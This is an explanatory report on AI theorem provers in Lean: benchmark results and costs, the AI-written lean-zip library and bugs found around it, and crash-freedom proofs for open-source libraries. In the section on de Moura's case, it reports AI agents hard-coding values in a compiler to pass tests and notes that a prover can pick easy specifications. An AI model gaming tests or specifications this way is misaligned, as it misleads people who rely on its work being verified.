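A problem with p = 10% has a 57% chance of being solved within eight attempts. For essays or ordinary-language proofs, this measure would overstate performance, because somebody would have to pick the good attempt out of the eight. Lean does that automatically, so extra attempts require only more computing.

Leanstral 1.5 solves 28.9% of FLTEval tasks with one attempt and 43.2% with eight. If every task had the same 28.9% chance of success, the same formula would give 93% for eight attempts, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty. Leanstral solves some fairly reliably and fails at more than half in all eight attempts. FLTEval is the closest of the five to everyday proof engineering, since its tasks come from a real repository with its own definitions and lemmas. The first Leanstral, from March 2026, scored 31.9% with eight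 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 39.6% at seven times the cost of Leanstral 1.5, but Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

An attempt by Pythagoras-Prover is a single proof written without feedback, while an attempt by Leanstral can involve millions of tokens of editing, checking and revising. Comparing pass@8 for one with pass@32 for the other is therefore close to meaningless without also counting the tokens.

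The two FATE benchmarks test knowledge of Mathlib, which competitions mostly do not. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that ByteDance's closed prover of that name searched the library about ten times per attempt on FATE-H and only once or twice on PutnamBench. Free provers were very weak on FATE until recently. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 2 of the 100 FATE-H problems and none from FATE-X, with 64 attempts at each problem. Leanstral solved 87 from FATE-H and 34 from FATE-X, slightly more than Seed-Prover 1.5's 80 and 33.

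### Errors and hints in the statements

Some of the high scores need qualifying because the benchmarks contained errors. For *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), Lean experts reviewed miniF2F and repaired about 15 errors. In one olympiad problem, for example, the task is to find all the numbers that satisfy an inequality. The formal version required only a proof that every solution lies in a certain interval, not that every number in the interval is a solution. A prover can score 100% on such statements without solving the original problems. Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph Prover, corrected 28 statements in PutnamBench, so some of the 85 problems that Leanstral missed may have been impossible as written.

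Many benchmark statements also contain the answer, like the one about the smallest prime. Liu and colleagues call this "Easy Mode", and it applies to about half of the PutnamBench problems. Their system is not given the answers. An open-weight general model, GPT-OSS-120B, first works out the answer in ordinary language and checks its reasoning, and then Goedel-Prover-V2 tries to prove that the answer is right. The system proved 36 PutnamBench problems, including 19 where it had to find the answer first. Language models got more than 80% of the answers right on problems where provers completed under 10% of the proofs, which suggests that finding the answer had already become easier than proving it.

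Memorised proofs are harder to rule out. When Leang and colleagues altered the miniF2F problems slightly, for example by generalising or rephrasing them, every prover they tested lost accuracy. They did not test Leanstral 1.5, so its 100% score may partly reflect familiarity with the problems.

All of these benchmarks also give the prover a finished formal statement. Someone who wants to verify a program has to write the specification first, and none of the five scores measures that.

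### The effect of a larger budget

Mistral AI ran PutnamBench with different limits on the number of tokens per attempt, always with eight attempts:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved | Share | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 7% | – |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36% | 100 |
| 1 million | 493 | 73% | 107 |
| 4 million | 587 | 87% | 47 |

Leanstral 1.5 solved about 100 more problems with each doubling of its token budget, up to 1 million tokens. The gain per doubling then fell by half, but only 179 problems were still unsolved, and it solved 94 of them when the budget was raised to 4 million. The gains had not clearly stopped at that budget.

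Most of the improvement came from token budgets larger than Leanstral's context window of about 200,000 tokens. Longer attempts depend on condensing earlier work, which the model was trained to do. Raising the budget from 200,000 to 4 million tokens increased the number of solved problems by 343.

A single score describes a downloadable prover poorly because its results depend on how much computing the user gives it. Leanstral solves 7% of problems with 50,000 tokens per problem, and the same model solves 87% with up to 32 million. Any estimate of what a free prover lets people do, helpful or harmful, has to include how much computing they can afford.

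### Cost per problem

Mistral AI puts Leanstral's average cost at about $4 per problem at the largest budget. It estimates $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5, whose strongest setting may use ten days of an Nvidia H20 chip on each problem. That estimate implies a price of about $1.25 per chip-hour. Mistral AI counts 587 problems solved by Leanstral and 580 by Seed-Prover. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 660 problems, and reported that it solved 88%, about the same share as Leanstral.

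Aleph Prover solved more problems than Leanstral but cost more per problem. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) gives an average of $54 per solved problem, with 637 solved. Logical Intelligence reported an average of $68 in January 2026, with 668 solved, and the average reached $74 in August, when Aleph had solved all 672. The company raised the spending limit in stages for the remaining problems, and the most expensive one cost $1,469. Leanstral had solved 87% of the benchmark at $4 per problem. At the time, Aleph's higher average seemed a normal price for also solving the last and hardest problems.

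### A proof about running time

Mistral AI's main example of reasoning about a program concerns AVL trees, a standard way to store sorted data. In a binary search tree, each node holds a key, with smaller keys to its left and larger ones to its right. Looking up a key means walking down from the top, so the time it takes depends on the tree's height. If n keys arrive in sorted order, a naive tree becomes a chain of height n. An attacker who can choose the keys can use this to slow a server down.

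An AVL tree prevents it by rearranging nodes after each insertion or deletion, so that the two sides of any node never differ in height by more than 1. Let N(h) be the smallest number of keys in such a tree of height h. One side must have height h − 1 and the other at least h − 2, so

```
N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) + 1
```

This grows exponentially, like the Fibonacci numbers, so the height is at most about 1.44 × log₂ n. With a million keys, the tree has at most 28 levels.

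Leanstral had to prove that insertion and deletion in an actual tree implementation take a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the number of keys. The implementation used TimeM, a wrapper that makes each function return a count of its steps along with its result. Leanstral first unfolded this wrapper to expose the counts, which were interleaved with the program's branching. It then showed, by induction on the structure of the tree and a case analysis of the rearrangements, that an insertion takes at most 48 steps per level plus a constant. Finally, it linked the tree's height to the number of keys. For a million keys, the height is 28 levels, which gives a limit of 48 × 28 = 1,344 steps plus the constant. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, and the model condensed its notes 22 times while working on it.

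The mathematical idea is standard in algorithms textbooks, so Leanstral did not have to discover it. The hard part was applying it to real code, where a proof has to cover every branch. That is also most of the work in verifying ordinary software. The theorem bounds the number of steps counted, not the running time in seconds. The proof is also a single success that the developer, Mistral AI, chose to describe. Mistral AI separately ran Leanstral on 57 code repositories to look for bugs, which gives a broader view of its use on programs.

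### Smaller provers and free frameworks

Much smaller provers do well on easier problems. With 32 attempts per problem, Pythagoras-Prover-4B solves 86.1% of miniF2F, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A model with 4 billion parameters runs on an ordinary gaming computer. But good training data gives less of an advantage on harder problems. Even the 32-billion-parameter version of Pythagoras-Prover solved only 93 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. Leanstral solved fewer than that when limited to 50,000 tokens per attempt, so its lead probably depends on long attempts with feedback from Lean.

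Another way to get more from a free model is to organise its work better. *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open-source program in which a "planner" keeps a short page of notes and hands out tasks to parallel "workers". The workers don't see one another's reasoning, so a bad idea is less likely to spread. A "verifier" then criticises each result without seeing how the worker reached it. On 185 theorems from undergraduate textbooks, with 100,000 tokens for each, this arrangement raised the success rate from 36.8% to 57.3% for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from 21.1% to 28.1% for the first Leanstral.

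The general model did better than the specialised prover both with and without the program. On its own, this is weak evidence against specialised training, because the budget was small and Leanstral does badly on small budgets. Later results are also evidence against specialised training.

### A general model overtakes Leanstral

The strongest evidence comes from *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a proving service for researchers that runs on a public supercomputer in Texas. The service uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose open-weight model that the team did not train further. In November 2026, the team reported that the model had proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at $0.17 each.

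The model reads the project, searches Mathlib, tests up to 32 candidate steps at a time in Lean, and edits the proof file when something works. On mathematics, it produces 59% of its reasoning tokens in the first third of a run and then mainly tries variations. If a run ends without a proof, a new run starts from the saved file and notes. The first run solved 85.7% of PutnamBench, and restarts raised this to 99.7%. Comparator, the checking tool for untrusted proofs, examined every result.

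The low cost depends on how DeepSeek prices tokens. During a long run, the model receives almost the same text again at every turn. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens for text its servers have already processed and $0.60 per million for new output. The repeated text made up 97% of the tokens and 20% of the cost. If it cost ten times as much, the average for PutnamBench would be $0.45. The team ran the model on research computers, so it did not pay these prices. The figures also leave out the hardware and energy needed to run the model at home.

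| System | Date | Weights | PutnamBench | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 2025 | Open | 13% | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | Closed | 88% (of 660) | $300 or more (estimate) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 2026 | Open | 14% | – |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | Open | 87% | $4 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | Closed | 100% | $74 |
| Eureka | November 2026 | Open | 99.7% | $0.17 |

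The developers calculated these costs differently, but that alone cannot explain a more than twentyfold difference between Leanstral and Eureka. PutnamBench problems are public, so a newer model may have seen solutions in training. This is less likely for problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Eureka proved all 12 of the Putnam problems and five of the six olympiad problems, although one of its olympiad runs used a different model.

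For software, Eureka's results on program verification matter more. It proved 188 of 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of programs with specifications, and showed that the remaining specification was false. It completed all 77 tasks in AlgoVeri, writing both the programs and the proofs. It also proved 585 of the 600 conditions in NTP4VC, a collection drawn from real verification projects. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained for mathematics, scored 18.5%, 23.4% and 3% on the same three benchmarks. Goedel-Code-Prover, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on proofs about code, reached 69% on VERINA. Training on the right subject therefore helps a good deal, but a newer general model that can work with Lean for hours does better.

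### The remaining gap to frontier models

PutnamBench no longer shows a clear gap. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a system called EasyProver around Claude Fable 5, a closed frontier model. EasyProver solved 669 PutnamBench problems, one fewer than Eureka. It also solved all six of the 2026 olympiad problems, while Eureka solved five.

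The models' scores differ widely when they work under the same rules and have little time. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) gives each model 100 unpublished problems, mostly at graduate level, with simple tools and 40 turns per problem. As of 29 October 2026, three Claude models and Aleph Prover had scored 100%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model behind Eureka, had scored 54%. Leanstral was not listed, but Mistral Large 4 Preview, a general model from the same company, had scored 10%.

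ProofBench's rules explain part of this. A proof counts only if the model submits it, and many of the weaker models used up their 40 turns without submitting anything. An earlier DeepSeek model proved nearly everything it submitted and still came near the bottom. Eureka allows up to 10,000 turns. The free model may therefore trail on ProofBench largely because it is slow and doesn't stop and submit in time, which a patient user can make up for. The gap may also be narrower than the DeepSeek score suggests if users can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 91% and belongs to the same family as the open-weight Kimi K2.5.

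Harder tests still leave room for higher scores. The EasyProver team created one by having a model write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translating them into Lean with Aeneas, and generating specifications for the result. The proofs have to deal with overflow, array bounds and loops as they occur in the translated code. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. The method also produces deliberately false statements, which a prover can only refute, so EasyProver may have left less than the remaining 47.3% unsettled. Ganguly and colleagues tested only their own closed system, so the size of the gap between it and free provers on this kind of problem is unknown. In mathematics, Lean maintains a leaderboard of theorems chosen to be mostly out of reach of the public frontier models at its launch. In late November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked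 first, with 264 solved.

Price is no longer much of a reason to prefer a free prover. On ProofBench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 99% of the problems at $0.23 each, while the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.13 per problem. A maintainer willing to use a commercial service would save about ten cents per problem by choosing the open model, but would get fewer proofs. The open model's advantage is control, since maintainers can keep unpublished code on their own machines and attackers can avoid a provider's monitoring.

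### Withdrawal and release rules

Mistral AI now marks Leanstral 1.5 as deprecated from 29 September 2026 and "being phased out", without naming a replacement. Deprecation is a step short of retirement. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026) lists the first version as retired on 30 June, with Leanstral 1.5 as its successor. The company's legal pages still list version 1.5 as active, with no retirement date. The PutnamBench leaderboard has since added an open-weight "Mistral Prover", which solved 97.9% of the problems with the help of proofs in ordinary language, but the deprecation notice does not mention it.

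If Mistral AI ended the hosted service, downloaded copies would still work, because they run without contacting the company. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Even if the company deleted its download page, the converted copies by mvid and sahilchachra would still exist, as would any private copies. Lean and Mathlib keep changing, so an abandoned prover's proofs will refer to lemmas that have since been renamed, but users can avoid this problem by keeping the old versions.

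It is unclear whether rules for general-purpose models apply to a specialised prover such as Leanstral. The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality" and their competence at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, with an exception for models that can do only narrow tasks. By the usual estimate (6 × active parameters × training tokens), Leanstral would cross that threshold after about 2.6 trillion tokens, including its base model's training, and developers often use more for models of this size. Its status therefore depends mainly on whether it is general enough. Mistral AI's legal information page, *Leanstral*, classes it as a "Specialized Model" and its base, Mistral Small 4, as a "General Purpose AI Model". A regulator might disagree, since the company's download page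 invites users to give Leanstral "any coding task". China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so they would not affect existing downloads such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The treatment of specialised provers may matter less than it did in July, since the model that does the proving in Eureka is general-purpose.

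## A proved-correct compression library and the bugs found around it

Benchmarks such as VERINA test provers on short programs. The best-known attempt to verify a whole library with AI is lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote and proved correct in early 2026. In April an outsider tested it with fuzzers and found two flaws, both outside the code that the proofs covered.

### How Claude built lean-zip

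Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran the experiment with what de Moura describes as minimal human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method it uses. DEFLATE replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes. After the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, Claude stated and proved theorems about it. A faster version, with a proof that it gives the same results as the readable one, was unfinished when de Moura wrote about the project.

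The full statement of the main theorem, with shorter names than the original, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

In the first line, "data" can be any sequence of bytes and "level" can be any whole number from 0 to 255, although zlib's own compression levels only go up to 9. The second line is an assumption, named hsize, that the data is smaller than 1024³ bytes, or one gigabyte. The last line is the conclusion that decompression returns the original data, with "ok" meaning that no error occurs.

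The size limit comes from fuel, a counter that falls at each step and stops the function when it runs out. Programmers often use fuel to guarantee that a function always stops, which must be established before Lean can be used to reason about the function in the usual way. Claude chose a limit that was sufficient to complete the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The limit was replaced by a maximum that the caller sets, which is useful in itself because the caller can now refuse a tiny malicious file that expands into an enormous one.

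The theorem alone does not show that lean-zip can read files from other programs. If Claude had misread the format in the same way when writing the compressor and the decompressor, the decompressor would still recover the original data. The evidence that lean-zip can read other programs' files comes from its test suite, which checks only examples.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on which functions a user calls. It covers ZlibEncode.compress and ZlibDecode.decompressSingle. In March 2026, kim-em's *lean-zip* described the package as Lean bindings for the C libraries zlib and Zstandard, and its examples called Zlib.compress. Someone who copied those examples was probably running the old C code, which the theorem does not cover.

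### Gopinathan's test

Kiran Gopinathan, who works on programming languages, tested the library over a weekend and published the results on kirancodes.me in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn of the proofs and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the C bindings, leaving only Lean code to test.

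The agent, again Claude, had a command-line version of the library and several free tools: the fuzzer AFL++, and AddressSanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and Valgrind, which watch a running program for memory errors and other operations that C leaves undefined. Claude started 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It supplied 359 starting files and wrote 48 more by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib. The fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times.

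They found no memory errors in the Lean application code, such as buffer overflows, use of freed memory or reads outside an array. But four inputs crashed the program. Gopinathan reported one flaw in lean-zip's archive parser and one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

### Two flaws from one unchecked number

Both flaws begin with the same mistake in lean-zip's parser. A ZIP file lists the compressed size of each file inside it. The parser passed this number to the runtime as the number of bytes to read, without checking it against the size of the ZIP file itself.

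A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, while the standard unzip program checks the listed size first and rejects the file. An attacker could use this to shut down a service that opens other people's archives.

No theorems covered the parser, so the flaw was a missing specification. A theorem about the parser's output might not have helped, because Lean's model of a program doesn't include running out of memory. The specification would have had to require that the parser never try to allocate more bytes than the file contains.

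The second flaw appeared when the claimed size was the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own bookkeeping, and the sum is too large for 64 bits:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23
```

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into that space, overwriting the memory after it. Attackers can often use such an overflow to take control of the program, though Gopinathan demonstrated only the overflow.

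This flaw was in the trusted base. The proofs assume that the runtime handles arrays as Lean's model describes, and in the model, adding 24 to a number never makes it smaller. A size check in the parser would have stopped the malicious ZIP file but left other Lean programs exposed. Gopinathan reproduced the overflow in five lines of Lean that did not use lean-zip, and found it in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

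Lean fixed the bug in version 4.29.1 on 14 April 2026, according to its release notes (Lean, 2026), and released the fix the same day in version 4.28.1 for people who had not upgraded. The runtime now checks this arithmetic and reports that it is out of memory if the check fails. A file that used to corrupt memory could still stop lean-zip unless the parser also checks the size. Gopinathan does not mention a parser fix in the post, and it is unclear when the parser received one.

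Morrison's project page had already listed two other weaknesses in March. While lean-zip extracts an archive, a local attacker could replace a directory with a link to redirect the files. The streaming functions also had no limit on their output. The theorem covers neither weakness, because the first depends on what other programs do to the file system and the second on how much data the caller accepts.

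### What the clean result is evidence for

Gopinathan considers the absence of memory errors the more remarkable result, but it is probably due mostly to Lean as a programming language, not to the theorem about compression. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example in which the program reads the first byte of a block, which would be a mistake if the block were empty. Lean accepts the line because it comes with a short proof that a block of this type always has exactly one byte. In other languages, the program would check at run time or, in C, might read whatever was in memory.

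An unverified compression library in a memory-safe language might have done about as well. Gopinathan did not test one, or run the original zlib for the same number of hours. The memory checkers also would not detect wrong bytes in the decompressed output, which is the error the theorem rules out. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the safety of compiled Lean code but weak evidence about the value of the proof.

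### De Moura's case for verification

De Moura argues for projects like lean-zip partly because AI writes code faster than people can review it, and people stop reading carefully once the code usually works. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL cryptographic library that exposed private data across the internet, survived two years of review when people still wrote nearly all code by hand.

De Moura argues that tests are not enough either, because an AI can learn to pass them without solving the problem. The essay's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but de Moura says it also contained values hard-coded to satisfy the tests. An attacker who had tampered with an AI's training data could also plant bugs that a known test suite would miss. A proof covers every input, and the specification doesn't depend on who wrote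 the code. For the same reason, de Moura wants the proof checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI.

The main objection to formal verification used to be the effort it took. ImperialViolet cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. De Moura argues that if AI makes proofs take little effort, developers can rebuild the most important software one layer at a time, starting with cryptography and basic libraries.

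De Moura's claim that a proof cannot be gamed is the weakest step in the argument. An AI can't get around a sound kernel, but it can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy or leave the awkward parts of a program without one. The second happened in lean-zip, apparently without any intent to deceive. A person can read a three-line theorem much faster than a compression library, so reading the theorems is still an improvement on reviewing the code, provided that someone also checks which parts of the program the theorems don't cover.

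### Whether the test refutes the claim

Several commenters on Hacker News called Gopinathan's title misleading because Lean had not proved the parser correct and the runtime was not part of lean-zip. One compared the title to announcing that a test suite had missed a bug in a file it never tested. Gopinathan replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target when people advertise it as verified, since a user whose money is stolen through a buffer overflow will not care which layer the overflow was in.

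Neither flaw is a counterexample to the theorem, and fixing both would leave it unchanged. But the critics' defence works only for a narrow claim about two functions, and Lean's promoters often made a broader one. On 8 May, more than three weeks after the runtime fix, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, still told an audience that AI had "proved the code correct". Gopinathan's post also blurs the distinction between the two claims. It describes the stripped-down code as "purely the verified code" but later explains that no theorems were ever proved about the archive parser.

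De Moura's essay is more careful than the slides about what remains to be done. He writes that a large gap separates lean-zip from a verified software stack, and he lists parsers and runtimes among the layers that still need proofs. The two flaws were in those layers. They are evidence that lean-zip was not yet safe to use on hostile files, but they also support the plan to extend verification beyond it.

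Some commenters worried that the runtime bug could also undermine Lean's proofs. Much of Lean is written in Lean, so in principle a memory error could affect how it handles a proof. Nobody in the discussion showed such an attack, and people can recheck a proof with nanoda, a proof checker written in Rust that doesn't use Lean's runtime. The risk is greater for proofs that depend on running compiled Lean code, such as those produced by bv_decide.

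The practical danger in April was probably small, since few organisations run compiled Lean programs. Gopinathan gave SampCert as a counterexample. Amazon uses this library to add random noise to data to protect privacy, but according to the Lean project's slides, its version bypasses the Lean compiler and depends on a separate code extractor.

### The CompCert precedent

John Regehr, posting as regehr (2026), compared Gopinathan's test with work some 15 years earlier on CompCert, a C compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves like the original C program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which Regehr co-wrote, describes testing CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed.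 Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

CompCert was no exception, but its bugs were in particular places. Six were in the front end, which had no proofs and prepared the C program for the verified stages. One of them concerned this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0.

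Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert could put −44,432 in a field that goes no lower than −32,768. The proof was correct only for the processor as modelled. The flaw in Lean's runtime was similar, in that a number was too large for the space available. In CompCert's case, the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

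The team spent about six years of processor time looking for bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages and found none, though it had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to more of the compiler. Regehr later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions and again found no wrong code. Other tests made CompCert stop with internal errors, but these don't count as wrong code because the compiler didn't finish.

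The Csmith test of CompCert is stronger evidence for verification than the test of lean-zip, because it checks whether compiled programs give the right answer, which is what CompCert's proofs are about, and includes unverified compilers for comparison. A similar test for lean-zip would give the same compressed files to lean-zip and the original zlib and compare the output. It would also show whether Claude had misread the format.

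### A cheaper proof about hostile input

In July 2026, the ImperialViolet blogger, inspired by lean-zip, wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Zstandard uses a table of states. In each state, the decompressor reads a few bits from the file, adds them to a base number and moves to the state with the resulting number. If that number were outside the table, a fast decompressor without checks would read the wrong memory.

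Language models proved that this cannot happen with any table the program builds. They also proved that the table has the right size, that each symbol gets the right number of states, and that each symbol in use has exactly one state leading to each possible next state. The program builds the table from probabilities stored in the compressed file, so this theorem, unlike lean-zip's, covers files an attacker has written.

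Several models could each do the proofs in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription's quota. The models had to rewrite some of the table-building code to make it easier to reason about. The finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard tool. The blogger also tried to replace slow Lean functions with faster machine code and prove the two equivalent, but this worked only for tiny functions.

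Most maintainers can afford the subscription at that price, and a free prover would save them little money on a proof of this size. Larger projects are harder to judge. Claude, a closed model, did the work on lean-zip. The published results for Eureka, the strongest free system, cover only short programs and individual proof obligations, so it is unclear whether it could build and prove a whole library.

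## Crash-freedom proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Claude wrote lean-zip from scratch in Lean, a language designed for proofs. Most of the software people depend on already exists, much of it in C, and its maintainers are unlikely to replace it with a slower Lean version. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, published proofs about existing code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

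Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens by arguing that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that people need ways to prove code free of them. The theorems cover a narrower goal, that the programs never crash or misuse memory.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Someone who wants to verify an old library usually has to work out what it is supposed to do, and the people who knew may have left. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this work by starting from tests that already existed. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with one or more entry points, small functions that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. A simplified entry point for a library that reads documents could look like this:

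```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    document *d = parse(data, size);
    if (d != NULL) release(d);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer supplies the bytes. The test contains no description of a correct document. It relies on a requirement that every parser shares, that no input should make it fail. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, describes an automatic conversion of such tests into specifications. In words, each specification comes to this:

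```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
the compiled program exits normally
```

A normal exit means no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Memory errors need to be listed separately from crashes because a program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running. If the theorem also requires the program to exit, it rules out files that send a parser into an endless loop, which attackers use to shut down services.

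The proofs improve on fuzzing because they cover every input. The number of possible files below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing can test a noticeable share of them.

### Proving it about machine code

The theorems are about the instructions that a processor runs, not the C source. The team compiled each program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set, and linked it with musl, a small version of the standard C library. The proofs use a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux services that the program calls. They don't assume that the C compiler is correct, because any mistake it makes is in the instructions that the proofs cover. This matters because every compiler tested with Csmith's random programs had produced wrong code for some of them.

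A small loop shows how a proof can cover inputs of any length. Written in a simplified language, this program adds up the bytes of a file:

```
i = 0
while i < size:
    total = total + data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The prover has to find an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here, 0 ≤ i ≤ size works. It holds at the start because i is 0. If it holds before a pass and the loop continues, then i < size, so data[i] lies inside the file. The invariant also holds after the pass, because i + 1 is still at most size. By induction, the program never reads outside the file, however long the file is.

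If the programmer had written "while i <= size" instead, i would equal size on the last pass, and the prover would have to show that size < size to prove the read safe. No such proof exists, and the goal where the prover gets stuck identifies the faulty case. In such cases, Claude prepared a fix and continued the proof on the corrected program. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

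Real invariants are much harder to find, because compiled code has no named variables or arrays, only registers and memory addresses. The prover has to work out which register holds i and show that no other write has changed it. This makes the proofs extremely long. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq for 239 entry points, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 per instruction. For cJSON, a small library that reads the JSON data format, second-hand accounts give about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 per line of C.

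The length of these proofs affects how long they take to check and how much work they take to maintain, though nobody has to read them.

### Other ways to connect a proof to existing code

Two other projects prove things about source code, which is shorter, but the proofs require more trust. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* concerns Binder, a part of Linux that lets programs exchange messages. The company used Charon and Aeneas to translate some of Binder's Rust code into Lean. It then proved that, whatever bytes a user's program sends, the code that unpacks them returns either a valid object or an error code and never panics (aborts). The proof assumes one unproved statement about the sizes of data types and relies on the translators and the Rust compiler being correct.

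In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, from C into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython, with 613,318 lines of Lean. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only tests connect the Lean translation to the C code, so a theorem that is true of the translation could be false of the original in a case no test covered. A proof about machine code doesn't have this gap, though it still needs an accurate model of the machine.

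### The libexpat flaw

One of the bugs that OpenNET lists was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML documents. Anthropic's disclosure record, *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat*, describes it as a buffer overflow. An XML document can begin with rules about which elements may appear inside others, and libexpat uses an array to track how deeply these rules are nested. A document can also load a second one, called an "external entity", which a sub-parser handles. The sub-parser resized the array to suit its own depth. If the second document's rules were nested about 32 levels deep and the main document's 64 or more, the parser could write past the end of the array.

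A fuzzer that makes random changes is unlikely to produce two linked documents with those depths. But a prover has to show that the array is large enough at every write, which it cannot do for this code.

The record lists Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's frontier models, as the discoverer. A strong model can also find such a flaw by reading the code, before any proof fails, so the number of bugs found doesn't measure what the proofs added. Measuring that fairly would require the same model to search the same libraries, at the same cost, without writing proofs.

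Claude and an outside security firm rated the flaw's severity as high, while libexpat's maintainer rated it as medium. The maintainer has to review and release the fix, and many maintainers have a backlog. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities from all its bug-finding work to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12% (Anthropic disclosure dashboard, 2026). Where Claude had to fix a library to finish a proof, the theorem is about the fixed version and is false for the unpatched versions that people still run.

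### What the theorems leave out

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. An encryption library that sent out its secret key would satisfy the specification, as long as it stayed within its own memory. Memory errors are still a sensible place to start, because *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the economics of verification, attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them.

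Anthropic went further with two programs, according to OpenNET. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. The lean-zip theorem does not establish such conformance. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved that it matches CPython's behaviour. Since Python has no complete formal definition, the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving up to about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

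The crash theorems also cover only the code that an entry point reaches, used the way the entry point uses it. The libexpat flaw, for example, can be triggered only in a program that loads external entities. If an entry point never loaded them, Claude could have proved it crash-free with the flaw still in the library. OSS-Fuzz entry points vary in how much of a library they exercise, so it would be misleading to describe the result as 123 verified libraries rather than 239 verified test programs.

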